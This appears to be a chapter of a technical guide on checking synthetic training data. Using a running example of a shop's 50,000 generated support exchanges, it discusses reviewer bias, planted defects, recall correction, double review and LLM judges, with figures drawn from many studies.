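*Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found reviewers rely less on a model's answer if they have to commit to their own before seeing it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project in which annotators chose their own labels before seeing the model's, some of which pointed to examples they had overlooked. The shop could hide the label on each exchange, have the reviewer choose one, and then compare the two. For refund exchanges, it could show the reviewer the customer's message first and ask what the policy allows. This doesn't work when the reviewer is looking for wrong words in the reply, because they have to see the reply to find them.

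Reviewers who record their own scores before seeing a model's can still accept its wrong scores. The teachers in *EduPanel* scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities before they saw the LLM judge's scores. Dong and colleagues had secretly changed some of the judge's scores by two points or more. Although the teachers knew that the judge could be wrong, they objected to only 44% of the 26 false scores that the researchers analysed, and to 10% of the judge's correct ones. Even when a false score was at the opposite end of the scale from the original, they objected only 55% of the time.

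### Reviewers who use language models

A reviewer may also have a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of the workers they hired online to summarise texts had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports a rate of about 30% on a similar task. The rate fell by half when the researchers asked workers not to use a language model and made copying text harder.

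Summarising is an unusually tempting task to delegate, and a newer study of ordinary survey work found a much lower rate of AI use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their work on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used it on a submission at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the study didn't track.

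The low average is less reassuring for a small team. If one of the shop's four reviewers relies heavily on a chatbot, a quarter of the team's verdicts may come from that chatbot, which may accept the same mistakes as the generator. Professional data workers also use chatbots this way. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for it.

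It is hard to detect that a reviewer used a language model when the reviewer only clicks "pass" or "defect". In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers online, and 44 of 100 had noticed workers using language models. The most common clues were suspiciously fast completion and the style of the writing, but a click provides no writing to examine. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included ratings, choices or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't cover. Workers were paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly forbidding AI.

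### Testing reviewers before and during the work

A pilot round reveals disagreements while they are still easy to fix. Every reviewer judges the same few dozen exchanges, and the group then discusses the differences and rewrites any unclear rules. A pilot would probably have exposed both the Hausa problem and the gap between the two Czech readers, but it won't remove all disagreement. Kunilovskaya and colleagues ran pilots and long discussions with 12 annotators, from master's students to professors, before they recorded how papers describe their reviewers. Agreement between independent readers was still only 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa.

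The remaining disagreements need adjudication by a third person, preferably a more knowledgeable one. A simple majority vote is less reliable. If a project chose three of the ten Kanuri linguists at random, those who preferred the Hausa would be the majority 18% of the time.

Blind second readings can also show how many defects a reviewer misses. Suppose an adjudicator confirms that all seven exchanges flagged by either of the shop's reviewers are defective. The second reviewer found five of them, and the first caught four of those five, which suggests that the first reviewer's recall is about 80%. Dividing the first reviewer's six defects by 0.8 gives an estimate of 7.5 defects in the sample. But five defects are too few for a firm estimate, and the method assumes that the reviewers miss different things. If both overlook the same subtle defects, the recall estimate will be too high.

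Planted defects give a more direct measure. The shop's developers take 50 exchanges that an expert has confirmed are clean and put one fault in each, copying the kinds found in the raw reading. A program scatters them among the real exchanges and removes them before anyone calculates the defect rate or trains a model. The reviewers know that planted defects exist but not where they are. Reading all 50 costs $15. If the reviewers flag 40 of them, their recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67–89%.

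Planted faults have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 false scores, mostly because the experts did not clearly agree or would have needed outside knowledge to see the error. That was fair to the teachers, but real defects often require outside knowledge to spot, so a test without such cases overstates recall.

Attention checks are a weaker test. In each set of 30 posts, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three that told the participant which answer to choose, and it excluded the work of anyone who failed two. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but a reviewer could pass them all without knowing the shop's refund policy.

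Reviewers also need enough time. In a survey of US data workers by CWA, an American communications union, more than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The shop's allowance of one minute may be enough to read an exchange but not to look up the policy, so the developers should time careful reviewers during the pilot. They can then check the work of anyone who is much faster. Speed alone is weak evidence of poor work. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy, although slower participants missed fewer errors once the analysis allowed for other differences. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), researchers looked through the answers of raters whom a program had flagged, for speed or other reasons, before deciding whether to discard them.

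### Correcting for missed defects

Once the developers know the reviewers' recall, they can correct the observed defect rate. Let p be the true defect rate, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of good examples that reviewers wrongly flag. Reviewers flag a share r of the defective examples and a share f of the good ones, so the rate they report is

q = rp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

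p = (q − f) / (r − f).

If the shop's reviewers catch 80% of planted defects and raise no false alarms, their observed defect rate of 3% implies a true rate of 0.03 / 0.80 = 3.75%. The batch then contains about 1,875 defective exchanges instead of 1,500. Dividing the confidence interval of 1.4–6.4% by 0.80 gives 1.7–8.0%, but this still treats the 80% recall as exact. The best estimate would be 4.5% if recall were 67%, or 3.4% if it were 89%.

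A single recall figure can mislead when some defects are much harder to see than others. Suppose that three of the six defects are misspellings and three are breaches of the refund policy, and that the shop's reviewers catch 82% of misspellings and 31% of policy breaches, the rates at which Beck's participants caught comparable errors. The sample would then contain about

3 / 0.82 + 3 / 0.31 ≈ 13.3

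defects, which is 6.7% of the 200 exchanges and more than twice the observed rate. Developers should therefore plant enough defects of each important kind to measure recall separately.

False alarms have the opposite effect, and even a few matter when defects are rare. If the reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of good exchanges, the corrected rate would be 2.5% instead of 3.75%. If they wrongly flagged 10%, as the teachers in *EduPanel* did, they would flag about 19 good exchanges in the sample, far more than there are real defects. The simplest remedy is for an expert to reread everything the reviewers flag, which takes a few minutes for six exchanges.

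Missed defects also weaken acceptance sampling. Reviewers with 80% recall would find a defect rate of about 4% in a batch where the true rate is 5%, so developers using the plan of 226 readings would accept the batch 45% of the time instead of 20%. The developers can restore the intended protection by multiplying the acceptable and unacceptable rates by 0.8, to 1.6% and 4%, and recalculating the plan. They would still accept a batch if reviewers found up to 8 defects, but the reviewers would have to read about 280 exchanges.

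## Having people accept, edit or discard every example

The shop's developers now estimate that their batch contains 1,875 defective exchanges. To deal with them, they can have people read all 50,000 exchanges and accept, edit or discard each one. If two people independently read every exchange and each catches 80% of the defective ones, discarding whatever either reader rejects would leave 75. The real number would probably be higher, because two readers tend to miss the same defects.

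### What happens to one exchange

Suppose a reviewer opens an exchange about a refund. The screen shows the customer's message, the refund policy and the label definitions, but hides the agent's reply until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The reviewer can accept the example, edit it, discard it or mark it as unsure. A second reviewer does the same without seeing the first one's verdict, and a program combines the two verdicts by rules the developers fixed in advance.

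Reviewers need to know when to edit an example and when to discard it. *UrduMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives clear rules for reviewing school exam questions in Urdu. People wrote the questions, but the rules would suit synthetic text too. Annotators chose the correct answer to each question and could edit the text if that was enough to fix it, for example by removing a duplicated word. They had to flag a question if it had no correct answer, had more than one, or referred to a missing picture. They weren't allowed to change a question's meaning or turn a wrong option into a right one. If they couldn't settle the answer after searching for about a minute, they marked the question "unsure".

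Under the same rules, a reviewer at the shop could change "emballage" to "packaging" but would discard a reply that solves the wrong problem. The "unsure" button matters because without it reviewers would have to guess, and nobody could tell their guesses from the verdicts they were sure of.

### Two workers for each sentence pair

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this kind of review in *WANLI*. They wanted training data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether, if one sentence is true, another must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

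They started from MultiNLI, an older collection of 393,000 sentence pairs, and picked out the pairs on which a classifier's predictions had fluctuated most during training. GPT-3 then received groups of five similar pairs and wrote new ones in the same style.

| Stage | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3 in the right format | 372,404 |
| Left after a program removed copies and other obvious failures | 287,241 |
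| Half on which the classifier's predictions varied most | 143,619 |
| Reviewed by people | 118,724 |
| Kept | 107,885 |

The filter that halved the data selected pairs for difficulty, not correctness, so people still had to find the faults. Liu and colleagues hired reviewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of 300 workers who took a qualifying test, 69 passed, and 62 contributed to the final dataset. The researchers read verdicts throughout the project, emailed workers individual feedback and removed those who were extremely careless. They paid $0.12 per pair, and the median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per pair.

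Each worker saw a pair without a label, could revise the wording, and then chose one of the three labels or discarded the pair. Workers were supposed to discard anything offensive or in need of heavy rewriting. Two workers reviewed every pair, and the researchers combined their verdicts as follows:

- If either worker discarded a pair, it was removed. About 9% of the pairs went this way.
- If both workers revised a pair, the researchers kept one of the two revisions, chosen at random. These made up 3.54% of the final dataset.
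- If only one worker revised a pair, the original wording stood.
- If neither revised it but they chose different labels, the researchers picked one of the labels at random.

A classifier trained on the reviewed examples did better on eight outside tests than one trained on MultiNLI, which is nearly four times as large. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the reviewers, because Liu and colleagues didn't test the unreviewed pairs for comparison. They write that testing each part of their process separately would have been too expensive.

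### Why rewriting was limited

Liu and colleagues discarded every revision that only one worker made, because many revisions made the examples worse. Workers often simplified difficult pairs and brought back the habits that had spoiled earlier datasets written by people, where particular words can reveal the label. A simple classifier given only the second sentence of each pair predicted the label correctly 49.6% of the time in MultiNLI and 41.6% in the new dataset, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

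The useful revisions were usually small. About three quarters of them changed a sentence's length by no more than two words, and many replaced a pronoun to make clear who was meant. A rule that allows small corrections but forbids rewriting would keep most of the benefit without requiring two people to make a revision.

### Labels chosen at random

The workers' kappa was 0.60 on pairs that neither had revised. Given the mix of labels in the final dataset, this implies that they chose different labels about 24% of the time. If one of the two labels is right in every such case, choosing between them at random makes about 12% of the labels wrong.

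A random choice picks each worker's label equally often, so on average the labels are no more accurate than if only one worker had labelled each pair. The second worker's reading did, however, lead to more discards and show which pairs were in dispute.

Liu and colleagues considered paying a third worker to label pairs on which the first two disagreed. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 of these disputed pairs and agreed on only 49%. Many of the pairs had no single right answer. One, for example, depended on whether a crime rate that has fallen by "almost half" has fallen by half. A third worker's vote would have settled such a dispute without making the label more correct, and the researchers argue that a model can still learn from either of two reasonable labels.

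That argument is fair for training data, where errors of this kind are scattered. It is weaker for the 5,000 pairs set aside as a test, where a model can give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong. It also doesn't apply when reviewers disagree about something they can look up, such as whether one of the shop's customers is entitled to a refund.

### One editor for each biography

*SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) relied much more on editing. The team had a Google language model invent people, first as lists of facts and then as biographies based on those lists. They meant the dataset for testing models, but suggest it could also be used for fine-tuning. Thirteen full-time reviewers in Hyderabad checked the material, one to each item.

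| | Fact lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 2,793 | 8,304 |
| Discarded | 64 (2%) | 3,612 (43%) |
| Edited | 1,216 (44%) | 4,555 (55%) |
| Average time per item | 154 seconds | 239 seconds |

In the fact lists, editors corrected impossibilities, such as a death in 2054 or a partner who had died decades before the person was born. In the biographies, they mostly made the text match the list. For example, they deleted a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis that the list didn't mention, and added a missing date and cause of death. They left only 137 biographies, fewer than 2%, unchanged.

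Yuan and colleagues say that editing is faster than writing, but they base this on earlier research and did not time anyone writing a biography from scratch. They leave the size of the saving as an open question. Judging by their figures, it may be modest. Reviewing all 8,304 biographies took about 550 hours, or seven minutes for each one kept, and the finished biographies average only 112 words. Someone who could write a biography from the list in seven minutes would have been just as fast, not counting the time spent on the lists.

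Editing also left errors behind, even though the researchers proofread the dataset themselves. The paper prints four finished biographies as samples, and three of them contain mistakes. One gives a birth year of 1931 where the list has 1901. Another dates an award to 1963 where the list has 1983, and the list's date is impossible because the man died in 1972. The third switches between "he" and "they" for the same person, although the instructions told editors to correct pronouns.

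Yuan and colleagues concede that editing is "unlikely to resolve more subtle biases and correlations". They found too many Western institutions and awards, and a Korean man who had served in the US military. About 5% of the invented people had a PhD, compared with 2% of the US population. An editor who reads one biography of a person with a PhD has no reason to change it, because the problem is how many of the biographies mention one. Similarly, 46% of the places named in Liu's dataset are in the United States, compared with 26% in MultiNLI, even though two people read every pair. Counting these features across the whole batch is a better way to find such biases than hiring more readers.

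### Full review in 2026

Developers still review every example when the set is small or the subject is sensitive. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) describes 502,818 training examples in five European languages, many of them translated or written by language models. People reviewed all 5,414 examples (about 1% of the collection) in which a user makes a harmful request and the model gives a safe answer. For most of the rest, two annotators read only 50 examples per language from each dataset. They rated 28% of the examples in one sample of Italian instructions as bad, and the researchers suggest fixing this with better prompts and filters.

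*StageWell* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Twenty-eight people with backgrounds in psychology or education edited 120 Chinese dialogues about pupils' problems, while the main training set had 12,445 examples. The editors removed inappropriate wording, made replies more empathetic and replaced generic advice with suggestions that fit a school.

The most elaborate recent design combines a model's checks with a full reading by people. In *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) created a year of conversations for an invented person, as if recorded by a wearable device, to test memory systems rather than to train a model. A language model summarized the year, then expanded the summary into months, weeks, days, single events and finally dialogues. People corrected each level before the model wrote the next, so that a mistake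 in a monthly summary would not spread to dozens of days.

People read the monthly summaries without help. At the lower levels, the model that wrote the text also marked possible problems in it before people inspected and corrected everything.

| Share marked by the model | Weeks | Days | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the level above | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Factual errors | 13% | 17% | 19% |
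| Unreasonable repetition | 7% | 10% | 12% |

For the repetition check, a program matched each event with the five most similar to it, which exposed cases such as the character reading the same chapter and having the same thoughts in different months.

The marks may also have drawn reviewers' attention away from unmarked text, as automated advice often does. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many problems people found that the model had missed, which would show whether the full reading was worth the effort. As a final check, they drew 20 corrected summaries at random from each level, and all passed, but a sample that small is compatible with a defect rate of up to 16% at each level.

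### Editing or discarding

How much reviewers discard depends on the material. In *Capturing Visualization Design Rationale* (2025), reviewers checked 362 generated questions about students' charts, each with an answer and a reason for the design, and kept 61%. Some of the rejected reasons were sensible but did not appear in what the student had written. For *MER-Bench* (2026), a set of memes with more positive rewordings, reviewers kept 3,117 of 6,695 candidates (47%), some only after substantial rewriting.

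Discarding is usually the better choice when a replacement is cheap. A new exchange costs the shop one cent, although someone has to read it too. Discarding is also a simpler decision than editing. Edits can introduce new errors, so an edited example needs a second look. After Zheng's annotators made dialogues sound more natural, they checked them against the source again to make sure no facts had changed.

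Discarding examples can unbalance the data. Yuan and colleagues had planned equal numbers of people from their chosen countries, but the final numbers were uneven because editors had discarded some examples. If the shop's batch contains 50 patronising replies to older customers, discarding them all would leave the model with fewer examples of a situation it already handles badly. Editing them would instead produce 50 courteous replies. The shop could therefore discard most defective examples and edit only those that cover rare situations.

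### Combining two verdicts

With two readers, the developers must decide whether one rejection is enough to discard an exchange. Suppose each of the shop's readers catches 80% of the 1,875 defects and wrongly rejects 1% of the 48,125 good exchanges, and their mistakes are independent. The developers discard everything rejected.

| Rule | Defects left | Good exchanges lost | Residual defect rate |
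|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 375 | 481 | 0.78% |
| Two readers, keep only if both accept | 75 | 958 | 0.16% |
| Two readers, keep if either accepts | 675 | 5 | 1.4% |
| A third, equally good reader settles disputes | 195 | 14 | 0.40% |
| An expert who makes no mistakes settles disputes | 75 | 5 | 0.16% |

Under the strict rule, a defect survives only if both readers miss it, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the defects, or 75, remain. Keeping an exchange if either reader accepts it leaves more defects than a single reader would, because each reader can overrule the other's correct rejection. This looser rule makes sense only if good examples are hard to replace and a few bad ones do little harm.

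The strict rule does more harm when examples are hard to replace. Tabassum and colleagues dropped a question if either annotator flagged it or was unsure, or if the two chose different answers. This removed 3,106 of 17,565 questions (18%), more than half of them because the annotators disagreed about the answer. Some of those questions were probably sound but difficult, so the rule may also have made the set easier.

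Settling disagreements between the two readers saves many of these examples. At the shop, they would disagree about roughly 1,550 exchanges, few enough for an experienced member of the support staff to read. A third reader who makes as many mistakes as the first two would be less useful. Majority voting would leave 195 defects instead of 75, because the third reader would sometimes side with the one who missed the defect.

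Labels need a slightly different rule because there are more than two possible verdicts. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a third annotator judged cases on which two had disagreed, and the researchers discarded a case if all three gave different answers. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish each spent six hours on 500 sentences. They agreed on 414 and discussed the other 86 until they reached a consensus. Discussing 1,550 exchanges this way would be slow.

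### When both readers miss the same defects

The figure of 75 depends on the two readers' misses being unrelated. If they missed exactly the same defects, the second reading would achieve nothing and 375 would remain. In general, when each reader misses a share m of the defects, the share that both miss is

m² + φm(1 − m),

where φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 0.2, a correlation of 0.25 leaves 150 defects and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 225.

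Readers don't have to influence each other for their misses to be correlated. It is enough that some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose that 1,500 of the shop's defects are wrong words, of which each reader catches 95%, and 375 are breaches of the refund policy, of which each catches 20%. Each reader still catches 80% overall, but the number that both miss is

1,500 × 0.05² + 375 × 0.8² ≈ 244,

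more than three times as many as 75. Nearly all of them are false promises about refunds, the more harmful kind. A third reader with the same weakness would only reduce the total to 192.

A second reader with different knowledge helps far more. If a support staff member catches 80% of both kinds of error, the two readers together miss 15 wrong words and 60 policy breaches, which brings the total back to 75. Two people with identical training are therefore a poor choice for double review, even if each has good recall.

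The developers can check whether the two readers tend to miss the same defects by planting the same 50 defects in both readers' work. If the misses are unrelated, about two of the 50 should get past both readers. If six do, the best estimate is that 12% of the real defects, or 225, will survive the review. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 105 to 446, so the developers would need to plant more defects for a firm figure. They should also keep planting them throughout the review, because the reviewers' recall may change over time. Reading 50,000 exchanges twice takes 1,667 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for each of four reviewers.

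## Using automatic checks to choose what people read

Ten weeks of double reading is hard to justify when more than 96% of the shop's exchanges have no defects. Reviewers can read less if software scores every example and sends them only those that look faulty. They also read a random sample of the examples that passed, to estimate how many defects the software missed.

### From scores to a reading list

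The simplest checks are fixed rules. *UPDESH* (2025) describes synthetic training data in 13 Indian languages. A program filtered the data by identifying the language of each text and measuring how often words repeated. It discarded less than 2% of most subsets. The text it caught included Bengali that the generator had written instead of Assamese, a similar language in the same script. Rules like these can't check whether a sentence is true. A classifier can learn to recognise one kind of fault, such as toxic language, in varied wording. An LLM judge is more flexible, because the shop can give it each exchange with the refund policy and the label definitions, and ask for a verdict and a reason.

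Suppose the judge flags 5,000 of the 50,000 exchanges, including 60% of the 1,875 defective ones. Reviewers read all 5,000, find their usual 80% of the defective ones, and discard those.

| | Flagged | Passed | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| Defective | 1,125 | 750 | 1,875 |
| Defects that reviewers remove | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Defects left | 225 | 750 | 975 |

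The residual defect rate is 975 out of 49,100, or about 2.0%. Reading the whole batch once would leave only 375 defects but take ten times as long. The judge makes the reading more productive, because 5,000 exchanges chosen at random would have contained only 150 defects instead of 900. But even perfect reviewers would leave the 750 defects in exchanges they aren't given to read.

A recall of 60% is plausible for a judge. *DKL* (2026) had a Llama model rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those with a perfect score. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed, but achieving that recall meant discarding 26% of one set of questions and 32% of the other.

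The shop can estimate how many defects its judge misses by having people review a random sample of 300 exchanges the judge passed, which should contain about five defects. If reviewers find all five, the estimated false-accept rate is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7–3.8%, or 320 to 1,730 defects among the 45,000 passed exchanges. Reviewers may well find fewer, because defects the judge missed are likely to be subtle, so the sample should go to the most knowledgeable reviewers. It also helps to mix these exchanges with flagged ones, so that nobody reads them less carefully because the judge approved them.

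### A judge that accepted too much

An LLM judge can pass most of a dataset and still be a poor guide to its quality. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat translated English benchmark questions into Indian languages. A model translated each question, and an LLM judge scored the translation out of 100 and marked any faulty words. If a translation scored below 98, it failed, and a model corrected the marked words before the judge scored it again.

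The judge passed 89.8% of the items at first and 48.5% of the rest after correction. Native speakers then read every item that still failed, and a random 20% of those that had passed. For every 10,000 items, the reported percentages imply these numbers:

| | Items | Items people read | Share they found faulty | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9,475 | 1,895 | 26.9% | about 2,550 |
| Still failed after correction | 525 | 525 | 54.8% | about 290 |

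The false-accept rate was 26.9%, and 45.2% of the persistent failures were acceptable as they stood. By these figures, about nine in ten of the remaining faulty items had passed the judge. An item that failed was only twice as likely to be faulty as one that passed, compared with 13 times in the shop's example. The researchers put the reviewers' corrections into the released test set, but nobody read the other 80% of the items that passed. Unless the team repaired those in some way the paper doesn't describe, about a fifth of all the items are still invalid.

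This calculation depends on where the 20% sample came from, which is unclear. According to the main text, it came from everything that passed, but a caption describes it as a sample of "corrected passes". If the caption is right, the 26.9% applies only to the 5% of items that passed after a correction, and nobody sampled the 90% that passed without one. The two rows of the table also use slightly different standards, because reviewers judged whether the passed items were valid and whether the failed items needed modification.

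Results varied widely by language. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali items they read valid, but only 49.2% of the Urdu items and 46.6% of the Tamil ones. They edited 82.0% of the Punjabi items and 35.2% of the Odia ones. They also edited 60.3% of the Nepali items despite judging nearly all of them valid, so many of the edits must have been improvements in wording. The paper doesn't give the number of reviewers or items per language, so it's impossible to tell whether low scores came from bad translations or strict reviewers.

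All of these were test items, for which a strict standard makes sense. If a translation drops the word "except" from a multiple-choice question, the marked answer becomes wrong. The false-accept rate therefore doesn't carry over to the same paper's training corpus, which has 2.8 trillion tokens and had much less human checking. For the corpus's twelve largest languages, Google's Gemma 4 translated the documents, scored its own translations and rewrote those below 75. People initially read 92 Hindi documents, while the released corpus has 172 million. Later reviews, which covered some languages more than others, found leftover English words and inconsistent technical terms. The paper reports no false-accept rate for the corpus.

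The team tested the judge by planting errors in translations: changed names and numbers, omissions, reversed meanings and mixed languages. It was worst at noticing omissions and leftover English, so the researchers refined its instructions. Native speakers found much the same faults in the test items that a different judge had handled. The most common were untranslated terms, mistranslations, and omitted or duplicated content.

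The corpus was still useful for training. A model trained partly on it solved 75.7% of a set of translated mathematics problems, compared with 67.7% for one trained on a mixture of public data. Each result comes from a single training run, and an average score on mathematics doesn't measure what the model learned from the mistranslations.

### Changing a label or asking a person

When a judge disagrees with a label, developers can either adopt the judge's answer or ask a person. The choice matters a great deal in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in four European languages. Each description came with a claim about the product and a label: correct, incorrect or unknown. If a laptop stand has a "silver finish", for example, the claim that it is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and a claim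 about its weight is unknown. The Amazon researchers built the dataset to test models, but developers could check training labels in the same way.

Seven models checked every label, each using three different prompts. The resulting 267,246 verdicts cost $290.50. A majority of the verdicts supported the original label in 11,310 cases, and the researchers accepted those labels without further review. An expert settled the other 1,416.

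The expert found that 946 of the original labels were wrong and that the panel had corrected 786 of them. That should leave 160 errors, for an accuracy of 98.7%. Scarinci and colleagues report only 95.0% for the panel, which means 630 errors. The other 470 were correct labels that the panel had overruled:

| Contested labels | Number |
|---|---|
| Original wrong, panel right | 786 |
| Original wrong, panel also wrong | 160 |
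| Original right, panel wrong | 470 |
| Total | 1,416 |

Adopting the panel's answers would therefore have fixed 786 wrong labels but made 470 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy only from 92.6% to 95.0%. Having the expert decide fixed all 946 wrong labels, assuming the expert was right.

These accuracy figures count every label that the panel agreed with as correct. An expert audited 400 of those labels and rejected 12, all from split votes. Weighting this result by how common split votes were gives an estimate of about 270 wrong labels among those accepted, and an accuracy of 97.9% for the final dataset. On that estimate, the panel caught about 946 of 1,214 wrong labels, a recall of 78% rather than the 95.2% that the paper reports. The paper also reports a precision of 98.0%, meaning the share of flagged labels that were really wrong, but this doesn't fit the expert's verdicts on the contested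 labels. Those verdicts put precision at 66.8%, which is still an excellent yield for the person who has to read the flagged labels.

The $290.50 covers only the calls to the models. At the shop's price of 30 cents a reading, the expert's 1,816 verdicts would have cost another $545.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Judges' mistakes overlap, so the design effect applies to them as it does to readings from a shared template. Scarinci and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent ones. Using different prompts for the same model added little. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much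 evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

A judge can share the generator's mistakes for the same reasons, since models learn from much of the same text and tend to have the same gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. If the shop's generator wrote "60 days" because many other shops allow 60 days, a related judge that hasn't been given the policy will probably accept the figure too. For the same reason, Gemma's approval of its own translations is weak evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may also have favoured its own writing.

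Switching to another type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with another type of model that developers use for the same job. The LLM judges also made nearly all of one such model's confident errors, so using one type to check the other helped little. The shop would probably benefit more from giving its judge the refund policy than from adding a second judge, because the judge could then check the reply against the policy.

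Developers can also require several judges to approve each example, but this discards many examples. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), 16,147 synthetic examples passed one judge, 9,312 passed two and 6,438 passed three. Going from one judge to three removed 60% of the examples and raised accuracy on the task from 91.0% to 92.1%.

### Starting with the most suspicious examples

If people can read only some of the shop's exchanges, the judge can rank them all by how likely they are to be defective, and reviewers can start at the top. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on labels that GPT-4o had given to images and short texts. A critic, either GPT-4o or another model, estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People then relabeled the items with the highest probabilities until the budget ran out.

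The researchers set each budget equal to GPT-4o's error rate, which is just enough to correct every mistake if the critic ranks perfectly. They then trained a small model on the partly corrected labels. The table shows the small model's accuracy on new examples when trained with the better of the two methods that Lin and colleagues propose.

| Task | Share of labels people reviewed | Trained on human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on partly corrected labels |
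|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models in photographs | 10% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 12% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Emotions in tweets | 18% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Types of clothing | 22% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.7% |
| Irony in tweets | 34% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.5% |

Partial review closed most of the gap in every task. The advertised saving of "up to 90%" in human work applies only to the car photographs, and the saving for irony was 66%. The simulated reviewers never made a mistake, because Lin and colleagues treated the datasets' existing human labels as correct. All the tasks had a fixed list of possible answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for free text such as the shop's replies.

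GPT-4o acted as its own critic in these runs. In a separate comparison of critics, another model was usually better than GPT-4o at ranking GPT-4o's errors. The researchers recommend testing several models on a small human-labelled set, then using the best one to write the labels and the second best to criticise them.

Reading strictly from the top worked better than choosing examples at random with probabilities based on the critic's estimates. The random version gave the examples people had read extra weight in training, to represent similar ones they hadn't read. With a budget of only 10%, some weights became enormous, and accuracy on the car photographs fell to 11.5%. But people who read only from the top never see a defect that the critic rates as harmless, so the shop would still need its random sample of passes.

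### When the judge flags good examples

Triage saves work only if the judge flags few good examples. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, when they corrected two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in logic. GPT-4 wrote the pairs in MALLS, which developers often use for training. Its creators had described the test items as human-checked, but Brunello and colleagues found that 42 of the first 100 formulas were wrong. One sentence stated that a vacation is relaxing if it has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula stated that every relaxing vacation has them. In FOLIO, 117 of 275 items were wrong.

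The researchers then had Gemma 4 judge each original formula and propose a new one if it found the old one wrong or ambiguous. In a simulation, a reviewer read the uncertain cases first, then the rejected formulas and finally the approved ones. Accuracy reached 90% after the reviewer had read 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. If the reviewer had read the original items in random order, reaching the same accuracy would have required reading 76% of each dataset.

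The reviewer's corrections account for only part of this improvement. A reviewer who reads 5 of 100 items can correct at most 5, and accuracy on MALLS rose by 32 percentage points, so at least 27 of those points came from Gemma's own rewrites. The simulated reviewer also never made mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, the reviewer had to read 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS to reach the same accuracy.

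Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. At that rate, a judge would flag about 1,400 of the shop's 48,125 good exchanges. The judge in the running example flags 3,875 of them, or 8%. If it flagged 30%, reviewers would have to read more than 14,000 good exchanges to find the same 900 defects. False alarms matter more in the shop's batch, where 3.75% of the items are wrong, than in MALLS, where almost half are.

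Automatic rewriting is also riskier when the data are mostly correct. Brunello and colleagues tried their method on a third dataset with no known errors, and the models' unnecessary rewrites introduced errors into up to 5% of it. If rewriting introduced errors at the same rate at the shop, the number of defects would more than double.

Judges often reject more good examples than Gemma did:

- In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini missed fewer than 0.5% of wrong answers to short factual questions but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.
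- In an audit for *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), people would have accepted 7 of 15 items that GPT-5 had rejected. They found fault with 2 of the 15 that it had accepted.
- In *PADMÉ* (2026), 8 of 10 examples that a second judge had rejected had valid labels, hardly a lower share than the 84.6% among those the researchers kept.

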